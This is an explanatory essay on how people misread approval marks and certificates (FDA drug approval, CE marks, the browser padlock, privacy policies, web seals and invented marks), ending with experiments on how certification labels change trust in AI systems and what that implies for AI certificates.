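The United States made child-resistant lighters compulsory in 1994. In announcing the rule, the CPSC warned parents not to let the lighters lull them into being less careful, and its chairman called the mechanism "merely a second line of defense". The rate of lighter injuries treated in emergency departments then fell by 78% among children under five and by 37% among adults. The adult decline was probably due in large part to a drop in smoking, so the mechanism does not explain the whole decline among children. The man who named the lulling effect had found it again with lighters, but this time the product was so much safer that the effect hardly mattered.

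An AI certificate may have a smaller margin of benefit than the lighter mechanism, so even partial compensation could cancel the benefit of a weak one. The mechanism cut the share of children who could work a lighter by a factor of almost eight, so children would have needed about eight times as much access to lighters to cancel the benefit. The marked chatbot in the example makes only a third fewer errors, and a user cancels that benefit by leaving 75% of answers unchecked instead of 50%.

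A stricter certifier would let users check less without acting on more errors. If the certifier marked only 5% of unsound chatbots, marked ones would get 2.3% of answers wrong. A user who had been checking half the answers from a random chatbot could switch to a marked one, stop checking and still act on slightly fewer errors than before. A user who stops checking because they wrongly believe the certifier is this strict acts on wrong answers 3.5% of the time, up from 2.6%.

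## What people believe drug approval means

Many Americans think the FDA is stricter about medicines than it is, much like the chatbot user who imagines a strict certifier. In 2009, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, who study how to explain medical evidence to patients, surveyed 2,944 US adults online. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

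Researchers have also tested whether explanations change people's choices, so drug approval is a useful guide to how people might misread marks on AI products.

### What approval requires

Before the FDA approves a drug, it must find substantial evidence that the drug is effective and judge that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks "to the population" (FDA, 2017). The FDA can therefore approve a drug that helps only a minority of the people who take it, works no better than an older drug, or seriously harms a few patients while helping many more.

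The FDA can also approve a drug for its effect on a surrogate measure, such as cholesterol level or tumour size, which should predict how patients will feel or how long they will live. About 59% of approved drugs have uses that rest on surrogates, according to OncLive's *Physician Expectations Regarding the FDA Approval Process May Differ From Reality*. For serious diseases, the FDA offers accelerated approval, which allows a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* explains that the agency applies its usual standard of evidence but accepts uncertainty about whether the effect on the surrogate will benefit patients. The company usually has to test for that benefit in later trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if none appears.

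New drugs also have a short track record. Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* reports that the trials behind new approvals had a median length of 14 weeks and a median size of about 450 patients. Suppose a side effect harms one in every 1,000 people who take a drug. If 450 people took it in a trial, there would be a 64% chance that none of them would be harmed, but about 1,000 of a million later users would be. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* recounts that the anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx had reached $2.4 billion in sales by 2003, before its maker withdrew it because of a link to heart attacks and strokes.

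### A randomised trial of short explanations

Schwartz and Woloshin's survey was also a randomised trial, and is the best evidence that people can overcome such misunderstandings. Participants chose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs, both free and with the same side effects. One reduced heart attacks, while the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. A control group read nothing more. A second group read that nobody knew whether the drug shown only to lower cholesterol would help patients feel better or live longer. A third group read that explanation, plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

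Schwartz and Woloshin then randomised everyone again for a choice between two heartburn drugs. According to CBS News' *Puzzling pills*, participants learned that both drugs were free and worked equally well, but the FDA had approved one in 2001 and the other in 2009. The explanation was that rare but serious side effects may emerge only after more people have used a new drug, and the advice was to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

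| Participants who | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Would request that drug if their doctor recommended the other | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |
| Said the older heartburn drug was safer | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| Chose the older heartburn drug and said it was safer | 26% | 41% | 40% |

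Even the control group knew that only one of the cholesterol drugs reduced heart attacks, yet 41% chose the other. The explanation added no new facts for or against the drug and only stated why the difference mattered. For both pairs of drugs, it changed the decision of about 29% of the people who would otherwise have made the less certain choice.

People also seem to have understood the explanation, not just obeyed it. Adding advice made almost no difference, and of the 19-percentage-point rise in people choosing the older heartburn drug, 15 points came from people who also said it was safer.

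The trial's choices were hypothetical, and participants made them soon after reading the explanation, with no advertisement or price favoring the other drug. About four in ten would still not have asked for the better cholesterol drug if their doctor had recommended the other one. The explanations concerned particular kinds of drug, so someone could have learned to be wary of surrogates and still believed that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs.

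### Surveys since 2009

Later FDA surveys suggest that the misunderstanding has persisted. *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) describes one survey of 1,744 US adults. More than half knew that the agency approves drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks, but only 25.1% understood that an approved drug may not help most of the people who use it, and 17.5% thought an approved drug would cure the condition it was for.

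In the same survey, 42.9% of people could not accurately report that approved drugs may cause harm. On the narrower question of serious side effects, the latest FDA study, *An Assessment of Terms and Phrases Commonly Used in Prescription Drug Promotion* (Betts, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), found that 20% of 1,069 consumers thought an "FDA approved" drug must not have any. The figure was 25% in 2009, but the two surveys may have worded the question differently, so the drop is weak evidence that people have learned much.

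People are also unsure which products the FDA approves. Brennan reports that 69.3% wrongly thought it approves all over-the-counter drugs, and 24.9% wrongly thought it approves dietary supplements, with another 24.5% saying they did not know. Thirty-one percent thought the FDA approves advertisements for prescription drugs, and according to the FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, about half did not know whether it does. People with these mistaken beliefs assume vetting that never took place, like the many young investors who suppose that regulation covers financial information from AI.

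Some people underestimate what approval means. Cleveland Clinic's *How Do Patients With Multiple Sclerosis Perceive the U.S. Drug Approval Process?* reports a survey of 3,533 people with multiple sclerosis (MS), half of whom did not believe that approval of an MS treatment meant its benefits outweighed its risks. EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt federal agency oversight of prescription drugs and vaccines* cites a poll in which only 47% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were confident that federal health agencies could ensure the safety and effectiveness of prescription drugs. A campaign that only told people to expect less from approval could therefore make some of them more mistaken.

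### How cancer patients understand approval

Cancer patients have more reason than most to learn what drug approval means. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 US breast cancer patients in early 2025. Many correctly said approval meant that a drug was "safe and effective" or that its benefits outweighed its risks. Others thought it meant the drug helped most people or was better than the standard treatment.

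These more hopeful readings would often be wrong. Over the past two decades, the FDA approved 24 breast cancer drugs for a total of 42 uses. A review cited by Forrest and colleagues found evidence that the drugs lengthened survival in 41% of those uses, by a median of 2.8 months, and improved quality of life in 14%. Eight uses received accelerated approval, and two of those approvals later ended because nobody had confirmed a benefit.

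Yet the patients described cancer drugs as trial and error, and many compared taking an approved drug of uncertain benefit to joining a clinical trial. They would accept that uncertainty if they had run out of options or if the drug might transform their prospects, but wanted better evidence when other treatments existed. So a patient can misunderstand what approval means in general and still be realistic about a particular drug. The participants may have been better informed than most patients, because Forrest and colleagues recruited them through support groups and almost two-thirds of them had degrees.

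### "Breakthrough" and accelerated approval

Few of the patients knew that the FDA has different routes to approval, and the agency's terms for them can mislead. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments for a serious condition. The company then gets extra help from the agency during development. But most people understand a breakthrough to be something that has already succeeded.

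In 2015, Krishnamurti and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to read one of five short descriptions of a recently approved drug, according to The Hospitalist. People who read that the drug was a "breakthrough" or "promising" were more likely to believe that it was effective and that the evidence for it was strong, according to the summary in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022). Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

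It is less clear that people are wrong to prefer breakthrough drugs. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reviews several comparisons with conflicting results. One study of 58 new drugs found no significant difference between breakthrough drugs and others in how long they held back disease or how many patients responded. Another, of 52 cancer drugs, found that breakthrough drugs did better on two of four scales of clinical benefit. Forrest and colleagues cite more recent evidence linking the designation to longer survival. The word "breakthrough" may therefore exaggerate the strength of the evidence but still lead people to somewhat better drugs.

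Companies do not always tell patients that a drug has accelerated approval. In a study the FDA published in 2018, 73% of 26 consumer websites for such drugs had some disclosure about it. Of those disclosures, 68% acknowledged that the clinical benefit was unknown, so only about half of all the websites told readers this.

The FDA has also tested ways to improve the disclosure. Its researchers showed members of the public a website for a fictitious drug with no disclosure, a disclosure in the technical language of doctors' prescribing information, or a disclosure in plain language. The technical version mentioned "response rate" and said that no improvement in survival had been established. The plain version said that the drug had returned blood counts to normal but that nobody yet knew whether it helped people "live longer or feel better". According to the FDA's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures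 on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022), preliminary results suggested that the plain wording helped people understand, although their understanding remained low overall.

Earlier focus groups may help to explain why. Participants read definitions of the measures that cancer trials use, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, and tended to interpret them all as measures of how long patients live. In two later experiments, the FDA found that disclosures could reduce this mistake.

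A commenter told the FDA that the sentence about living longer or feeling better was too simple and could put patients off drugs they need. The agency planned another study, including versions without the sentence. The concern is reasonable, since a disclosure that made people reject good drugs would replace one error with another. But leaving the sentence out also affects patients' choices, because many will assume that an approved cancer drug has been shown to prolong life.

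### What doctors and pharmacists know

The patients Forrest and colleagues studied coped with uncertainty largely by trusting their doctors. One said, "If you are confident, then I will be confident". But many doctors do not know what approval requires either. In a 2016 survey, only 27% of physicians correctly answered at least two of three questions about the FDA's standards, and 46% did so for questions about the breakthrough designation. Betts and colleagues found that 13% of 1,080 primary care physicians thought an approved drug must have no serious side effects. Of the same physicians, 36% thought the phrase "proven effective" implied a guarantee of success, compared with 42% of consumers.

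Pharmacists did better when Herink and colleagues asked them the same questions in 2019. At least two answers were right for 58% of them on approval and 78% on breakthroughs. Almost all (91%) knew that approval means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 42% wrongly thought it also means that the drug works as well as others for the same condition. The scoring was rather harsh on one question, because respondents lost the mark if they thought that approval requires a statistically significant result, even though trials that persuade the FDA usually have one. Only 226 pharmacists replied, 9.6% of those invited, and those who knew most may have been the most willing to take part.

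Herink and colleagues asked pharmacists to choose between two imaginary drugs, one described as a "breakthrough" and the other described using the FDA's definition of that word. The two descriptions meant the same thing, but 88.5% of pharmacists chose the "breakthrough". Since 66.8% had correctly answered that the designation requires only preliminary evidence, at least 55% must have known this and still chosen the "breakthrough". Knowing the definition of a label may not be enough to stop people from being swayed by it.

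Doctors know even less about the approval of medical devices, the category that includes medical AI. In a survey of 509 internists, cardiologists and cancer specialists, 41% said they had at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs, but only 17% said so for devices (University of California, San Francisco, *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process*). Yet 66% thought the standard for approving new devices was about right. At least 49% therefore approved of a standard they did not claim to understand even moderately well, which comes close to assuming that devices have been properly vetted.

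The People's Pharmacy reports that about a third of the doctors in this research did not know what a surrogate measure was. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* reports that fewer than half of physicians said they told patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate, and at least a third did not think it relevant. A patient who relies on a doctor's judgement may therefore be relying indirectly on the FDA's approval, without being told about the uncertainty behind it.

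### When a wrong belief leads to a wrong decision

People can misunderstand approval and still be right to take an approved drug. For example, *Do patients trust the FDA?* (2017) found that patients knew little about how the FDA approves generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name ones, but believed they were safe and effective. That belief is mostly right, and learning about the approval process would probably not change what patients take.

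An exaggerated belief matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose a drug helps two in ten patients, but a patient believes it helps eight in ten. The drug is worth taking if its burden (side effects, cost and inconvenience) is less than a fifth of what the patient would gain if it worked. This patient would accept a burden of up to four-fifths of that gain, so they decide wrongly only if the burden is between one-fifth and four-fifths. A patient who knew the true odds would also take a cheap drug with mild side effects.

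The belief does more harm when a patient must choose between two approved drugs, because someone who thinks both must be extremely effective has little reason to ask which has the better evidence. It could also make patients slow to notice harm. Brennan quotes FDA researchers who worried about this because some side effects mean that a patient should stop a drug or change the dose. A patient who believes that approved drugs have no serious side effects may attribute a new symptom to something else. Watching for side effects is most patients' closest equivalent to checking an AI's answers, and they could easily stop doing it.

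The same belief can affect public decisions. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced a protein in the brain. Officials later asked for comments on whether Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, should pay for such drugs. *A review of public comments* quotes one person who argued that "anything that is FDA approved has already been carefully considered". The FDA had considered the drug carefully, but it had concluded only that the drug was reasonably likely to help, so Medicare had to decide whether to pay for it before anyone knew if it did.

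### How far this applies to AI

For prescription drugs, one regulator applies one legal standard, companies must run trials before they can sell, and patients take the same substance that researchers tested. These features limit how wrong someone can be about what approval means. A person who thinks an approved drug must be extremely effective is exaggerating what approval shows, but the FDA did look at whether the drug works. By contrast, someone who thinks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice is mistaken about what the auditors examined.

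As the earlier example of a data security mark showed, mistaking what a mark covers can harm users more than overestimating how strict the certifier is. The variety of AI marks probably makes such mistakes more likely. If a quarter of Americans believe that the FDA approves dietary supplements, people will presumably find it even harder to remember which of several certifiers examined a chatbot, and for what. Patients could also misunderstand medical AI in two ways at once. They may think that a device with 510(k) clearance has FDA approval, and that approval means it is extremely effective. Doctors might not correct either mistake, because few claim to understand the rules for devices.

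Schwartz and Woloshin's advice to prefer a longer track record would also be less useful for AI. A drug stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, so an old drug is usually a safer choice than an equally effective new one. A chatbot's name may be several years old while its current model has been in use for only a few weeks. Choosing an older model would not solve this, because it might give worse answers.

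A chatbot also has no prescriber. When a doctor prescribes a drug for a use the FDA has not approved, known as off-label use, the doctor has at least considered whether it suits the patient. Nearly all the primary care physicians in Betts and colleagues' study knew what "off-label" meant, compared with about half of consumers. Asking a chatbot certified as an office assistant about ibuprofen is similar to taking a drug off-label, except that no doctor is involved and the person may not realise they are doing it.

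Other differences should make the problem milder. No AI certificate has anything like the FDA's reputation, and most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so many users may not rely on a mark enough for misreading it to matter much. AI answers are also often easy to check. The person with the sore back can ring a pharmacist in ten minutes, whereas a patient cannot test a tablet before swallowing it. But this protects people only if they make the call, and the main harm from misreading a mark is that they become less likely to check.

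Misreading seems likely to be a worse problem for AI marks than for drug approval when the mark does not concern accuracy and a wrong answer could do serious harm. It should matter less for everyday tasks, where users soon notice mistakes. The 39% and 25% figures depend on what Americans expect of one particular agency, so they do not estimate how many people would misread an AI mark. The finding that a sentence of explanation can improve choices may apply better to AI marks. For a certificate on data security, that sentence could be "The auditors did not test whether this chatbot's answers are correct."

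## What people read into safety marks and web seals

Many people look for safety marks without knowing what they mean. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which regulates most consumer products in the UK, asked 2,490 adults about the marks on goods in July 2024 (OPSS, 2024). 39% said they would look for the CE mark when buying an electrical appliance, but only 25% could pick its meaning from a list. So at least 14% would look for the mark but could not identify its meaning, which is more than a third of those who would look for it.

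Like AI certificates, marks on goods and websites vary much more than drug approvals in what they cover and who awards them, so they are a better guide to which kinds of mark people misread.

### The CE mark

On most consumer goods, the CE mark is the maker's own declaration, as it will be for many high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The mark shows that the manufacturer has checked the product against EU requirements, according to the *CE marking* page of HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Business Companion, a guide to trading law for UK businesses, explains that self-declaration requires no independent testing or review.

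The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) warned that consumers cannot assume a toy car or a bicycle helmet is safe just because it has the mark. It reported that an average of 800 products a year had to be taken off the European market because they were neither safe nor healthy. It is hard to estimate the risk from that number without knowing how many products carry the mark and how many unsafe ones the authorities miss.

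The 25% in the OPSS survey probably overstates how many people understand the mark. The correct answer was that the product conforms to European health, safety and environmental standards. Someone could choose it while believing a government laboratory had tested the product.

Some people believe that products are tested before they go on sale. In focus groups that OPSS held in 2023, one e-bike owner took safety for granted because products "have passed tests before sale in this country". In 2021, a younger participant told OPSS that they often ignored labels because "I assume it's regulated". These remarks don't show how common the belief is, but 74% of the 10,060 people in the full 2024 survey agreed that regulations make products sold in the UK generally safe. Only 9% put safety among their top three considerations when choosing a product. A CE mark may make very little difference to people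 who already assume that someone has vetted everything on sale.

The e-bike groups also suggest how proxies might affect precautions. Most owners of e-bikes and e-scooters avoided charging them unattended for fear of fire. Those who did leave them charging unattended mostly saw no reason to worry, particularly if they had bought from a reputable brand. Participants also said they would assume a battery or charger was safe if it came from a reputable brand or carried safety marks. Yet everyone in the group of people who had experienced a safety problem had been using the original battery. This pattern resembles Viscusi's account of parents and medicine bottles, but conversations with 36 people cannot show that a brand or a mark made anyone careless.

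People may also fail to recognise the mark itself. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, surveyed 984 people online and found that 49% did not recognise the genuine CE mark in a side-by-side comparison. If the comparison showed only two marks, guessing would have produced about the same result.

### The browser padlock

Since the 1990s, browsers have shown a padlock beside the address of any website that uses HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts traffic between the browser and the site. The padlock means that outsiders cannot read or alter that traffic, but it does not mean that the site is honest. A phishing site, which imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords, can also use HTTPS and display the padlock.

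The largest study of what users think the browser padlock means comes from Google. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users. Of these, 70% ticked that the connection was secure, 74% that the website itself was secure, and 51% that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected just a secure connection, 59% expected that and something else, and 30% expected only other kinds of protection.

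The 11% figure understates how well informed people were, because anyone who also ticked the vague statement that "the website is secure" counted as having a misconception. The 51% figure is more worrying, because phishing depends on people entering data.

People also seem unaware that they misunderstand the padlock. In *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*, Carroll describes a UK study in which 63% of 463 people thought they knew its meaning but only 7% gave it correctly, so more than half were wrong without realising it. By contrast, 35% of people in the 2024 OPSS survey said they did not know what the CE mark meant.

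A much larger international survey by Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022), *A World Full of Privacy and Security (Mis)conceptions?*, found more uncertainty than firm error. It asked 12,351 people in 12 countries how far they agreed with true and false statements about HTTPS and seven other security topics, and average scores on every topic were near the middle of the scale. But Herbert and colleagues reversed the ratings of true statements before averaging, so a person who agreed with everything would also have scored closer to the middle. The HTTPS examples they give are also about whether an internet provider or someone sharing the computer can see a person's browsing, not whether a site is honest. The result therefore doesn't rule out that many people think a padlock means an honest site.

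### What people did when they saw the padlock

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also tested whether the padlock affects decisions. They showed each participant the same unfamiliar online shop, with an address bar randomly assigned to have a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon.

| Icon beside the address | Would probably continue with the order |
|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% |
| Neutral settings icon | 53% |
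| No icon | 50% |

The researchers asked people who had seen the padlock where they would click to learn more about the shop's trustworthiness. Half clicked the padlock, and only 6% clicked the web address. The address is often the best clue that a site is an imitation, so many people would have checked the mark instead of better evidence.

These were hypothetical purchases, and research on actual behaviour is mixed. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite one experiment in which more people clicked phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of HTTPS. In another, all participants entered their banking passwords even though the padlock was missing, which suggests that many people do not notice the padlock. In *'SSL?! What on earth is that?'* (2024), a small study of smartphone browsing, nobody correctly identified the fake website. One participant looked for HTTPS,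 which most phishing sites have, and did not usually scrutinise the address, which would have been a more useful check.

The earlier formula for how much a user can learn from a mark shows how weak that check had become. Slides by von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite the security company PhishLabs, which found that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that produce a padlock. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that people loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS. As a rough illustration, suppose that 95% of honest sites and 83% of phishing sites have a padlock, and that someone thinks a link in an email is equally likely to lead to either. If they see a padlock, the chance that the site is honest is

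0.95 / (0.95 + 0.83) ≈ 53%

and if they do not, it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.17) ≈ 23%.

A padlock should barely reassure this person, but a missing one should worry them a good deal. So some of the people who hesitated over the shop with no icon were reacting sensibly. The experiment cannot show how much of the 24-point gap came from this sensible caution and how much came from people finding the padlock too reassuring.

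Trusting the padlock may once have been a better rule. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS. *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself* (2020) found that phishing sites increasingly used HTTPS over the years. If few phishing sites used it at first, the padlock was decent evidence that a site was honest, though it never certified this. Its official meaning hasn't changed, but it has lost most of its value as a proxy for honesty.

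Google gave similar reasons for dropping the padlock. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace it with a neutral settings icon from that September, because HTTPS had become normal, nearly all phishing sites used it, and users still misunderstood the padlock after a 2016 redesign. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the FBI had told the public in 2019 not to trust a site "just because it has a lock icon", but this had apparently not corrected the misunderstanding either. Chrome still shows the more informative signal, a warning when a connection is not secure.

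### Privacy policies and web seals

Many people treat the existence of a privacy policy as a kind of certificate, although no certifier is involved. In 2003, Joseph Turow of the University of Pennsylvania reported that 57% of US adults who used the internet at home wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. In 2014, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of US internet users thought a privacy policy ensured that the company kept all their information confidential. A policy only has to describe what the company does with the data, which may include selling it. The two surveys worded the statement differently, so they do not show whether people became better informed between 2003 and 2014.

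Web assurance seals have a certifier. In the late 1990s, accountants in the United States and Canada began awarding a seal called WebTrust to online shops whose business practices, transactions and protection of customers' information met set standards. Houston and Taylor (1999) reported an "expectation gap", in which consumers thought the seal also covered the quality of the goods. People would be making much the same mistake if they took a data security certificate as evidence that a chatbot's answers are accurate.

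But a misunderstood seal does not always make people trust a shop more. The web business that McKnight and colleagues studied gained nothing significant from displaying its seals. Misreading a mark can mislead people only if they notice the mark and care about it.

### Marks that do not exist

People sometimes claim to recognise marks that nobody has ever awarded. Amtivo's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem* (2026) reports a survey of 1,560 UK adults, who saw ten real marks and three that Amtivo had invented. Almost a third (31.9%) claimed to recognise at least one of the invented marks. Amtivo sells certification and advises consumers to look for accredited certifiers, so it has an interest in alarming results.

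The detailed answers are less alarming. Only 16.7% of respondents, about half of those who claimed to recognise an invented mark, said they knew what one meant. At most 11%, the total across all three invented marks, said that one had been useful to them or that they had relied on it. The most commonly recognised was UKPAS, supposedly a scheme for plumbers, which some respondents may have confused with the similarly named UKAS, the UK's real accreditation service.

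Genuine marks that few people know did little better than invented ones. 1.0% of respondents said they had relied on TrustMark, a government-endorsed scheme for tradespeople, for an important decision, the same share as for RESA, an invented electrical safety authority. New AI certificates will probably start in TrustMark's position. Most people will never have seen them, and a few won't be able to tell them from invented ones.

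A dishonest company could exploit this, because few people check whether a mark is genuine. In the Amtivo survey, 55% had never checked and another 17% would not know how. TrustMark warns that a growing number of firms display its logo without being registered.

People also overestimate how well they understand real marks. About 54% of respondents to an Amtivo survey said they knew what CE or UKCA (the British equivalent) marking meant. When OPSS tested people, only 25% chose the right meaning for CE and 21% for UKCA. The surveys used different samples and questions, but the gap suggests that researchers should test whether people understand the marks instead of asking them if they do.

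### Why people read some marks better than others

OPSS tested seven marks in 2024 by asking people to choose the closest definition of each.

| Mark | Meaning | Chose the right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Age warning | Not suitable for children under a certain age | 55% |
| Furniture fire label | Filling and covers resist cigarettes and matches as the rules require | 50% |
| CE mark | Conforms to European health, safety and environmental standards | 25% |
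| Lion Mark | An industry association considers the toy safe and of high quality | 25% |
| UKCA mark | Conforms to UK health, safety and environmental standards | 21% |
| BSI Kitemark | Tested and checked against a recognised industry standard | 20% |
| Radio equipment pictogram | Radio equipment with restrictions in some European countries | 8% |

The scoring slightly understated how well people understood the Kitemark, because another 19% thought it meant that a product conforms to UK standards, which is nearly correct. Even so, people understood the age warning and the fire label at least twice as often as any other mark.

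Each of these marks concerns one easily imagined danger. The age warning also shows a child's face with a line through it. People with children at home identified it no more often than people without, so most people probably work out its meaning from the picture rather than from experience. But a picture is not enough by itself. The radio pictogram did worst of all, presumably because few shoppers have reason to think about restrictions on radio equipment.

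The CE mark's two letters give no clue to its meaning, which seems to be why people most often said they did not know what it meant. This ignorance is not harmless, because some people look for the mark anyway. The padlock and the phrase "privacy policy" have everyday meanings much broader than what they guarantee, so people readily form beliefs about them that are often wrong and can be confident.

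Grades may also help by letting people compare businesses. People in Amtivo's survey had relied most on the Food Hygiene Rating Scheme, under which local inspectors rate restaurants and other food businesses from 0 to 5. 34% had used it for an important decision, compared with 8% for CE or UKCA marking. Of those who had seen a hygiene rating, 98% claimed to know what it stood for. That is surely too high, and some may think a clean kitchen means good food. But a customer who sees a 3 can tell that other restaurants did better, whereas a CE mark looks the same on a product that barely meets the requirements as on one that far exceeds them.

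People have little chance to learn what a mark adds when it appears on nearly everything, as the CE mark and the padlock do. They seldom see a similar product without it, and they cannot use it to choose between two products that both have it. An AI certificate could have the same problem if most large developers obtained one.

These comparisons involve only a handful of marks that differ in many ways, so they cannot show how much each feature matters. They do suggest that the wording of an AI certificate would affect how people misread it. Most users who saw "ISO/IEC 42001" on a chatbot's website would probably not know what it meant, as with the CE mark. Many would take "Certified for responsible AI" to cover the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, much as people read too much into the padlock. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the second kind of wording, and Anthropic's 2025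 announcement used both kinds in its heading.

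## What experiments with AI certificates and approvals have found

Supporters and critics of certification both assume that marks change what people do. A third view is that marks hardly matter, because people soon judge an AI product by how well it works. This fits what McKnight and colleagues found when they studied a web business, where seals made little difference and the quality of the site came to matter most.

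Experience can also be much stronger evidence than a mark. In the earlier example, a certifier's mark tripled the odds that a health chatbot was sound. Suppose again that sound chatbots get 2% of answers wrong and unsound ones 10%. Each answer that a user finds to be right then multiplies the odds by

0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09

so 13 right answers in a row are worth as much as the mark. An answer that turns out to be wrong divides the odds by five. After one such answer, the chance that a marked chatbot is sound falls from 82% to 47%, which is below the 60% for a chatbot about which the user knows nothing.

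But this only works if users find out which answers are right. Someone who finds out for one answer in 20 would need about 260 answers to learn as much as they would from the mark. People also have to make some decisions before they have any experience, such as whether to let a hospital's new AI tool read their scan. The third view should therefore hold best for things like route planners, which people use often and whose mistakes they notice.

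### How much marks raise stated trust

Most experiments on AI certificates ask people how much they would trust an imaginary system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services, and rated both systems again as if each had received it.

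Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Participants still trusted high-stakes systems with the label less than low-stakes systems without it. The experiment had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Many could probably guess what result the researchers expected, and some may have raised their ratings to match it.

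The label is awarded for meeting 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability (such as keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues separately interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label did not cover how often the AI was right. Some also warned that it could lead to "blind trust" without accuracy figures. Yet the survey participants' median trust rose in all six scenarios, including medical diagnosis. Part of this rise was reasonable, because the interviewees worried mostly about their data, which the label does cover. But the survey participants rated their trust in the AI as a whole, and only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns, while 81% said they would prefer an AI that had it. Some of them may have thought the label covered more than it did, like the shoppers who thought the WebTrust seal covered the quality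 of the goods.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a label or to a control group that saw none. The main scenario involved MyJob, a fictional system that decides whether to invite job applicants to an interview. For the first two experiments, the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct messages. Most lived in Germany, and their average age was about 28. The third experiment used a UK sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and added a low-stakes system that recommends music. The label had a simple version and a more detailed one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group.

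| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in trust, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey, high-stakes uses | 302 | Digital Trust Label | 9% |
| Swiss survey, low-stakes uses | 302 | Digital Trust Label | 7% |
| MyJob, first experiment | 128 | Simple | 16% |
| MyJob, second experiment | 232 | Simple | 34% |
| MyJob, second experiment | 232 | Detailed | 44% |
| MyJob or music system, third experiment | 846 | Detailed | 13% |

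*The last four rows show cognitive trust, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, on a seven-point scale.*

The same simple label had twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first, even though the scenario was the same and the participants were similar. The detailed label had less than a third as much effect in the third experiment as in the second. The third result deserves the most weight because its sample was the largest and the closest to the general public. It is also fairly close to the Swiss figures.

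Even 13% may be too high for real products. In the third experiment, everyone read that some AI systems had received a certification label, and the description of each unlabelled system stated that it had not received one. The 13% therefore includes any trust that the unlabelled systems lost because of this statement, and companies rarely advertise that they lack a certificate.

The label also raised affective trust, by 0.94 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.79 for cognitive trust. One of the questions on affective trust was whether "MyJob cares about my well-being". A panel of experts that might establish a hiring system's fairness could hardly establish that it cares about applicants, so people seem to have taken the label as a sign that the system was good in general.

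### Why one experiment found no general effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which trust seals for AI systems generally did not affect participants' trust. Trust in the AI did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

If this explanation is right, the average effect depends on how many people trust the issuer. Suppose a seal raises trust by 10 points out of 100 among people who trust the issuer and has no effect on anyone else. If 80% trust the issuer, the average rise is 8 points, about what Scharowski and colleagues found. If only 20% do, the average rise is 2 points, which an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss. De Almeida and colleagues gave people good reasons to trust the issuer. In their third experiment, participants read that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a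 panel of experts checked the system.

Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, also found that the source of a certificate matters. Self-certification by companies had a negligible effect on how trustworthy people thought an AI application was. In real life, however, people often cannot tell who did the checking, as with the CE mark.

The evidence for the issuer explanation has a weakness, though, because researchers cannot easily randomly assign people to trust an institution. People who trust a certifier may simply be more trusting in general, and so also rate AI systems higher.

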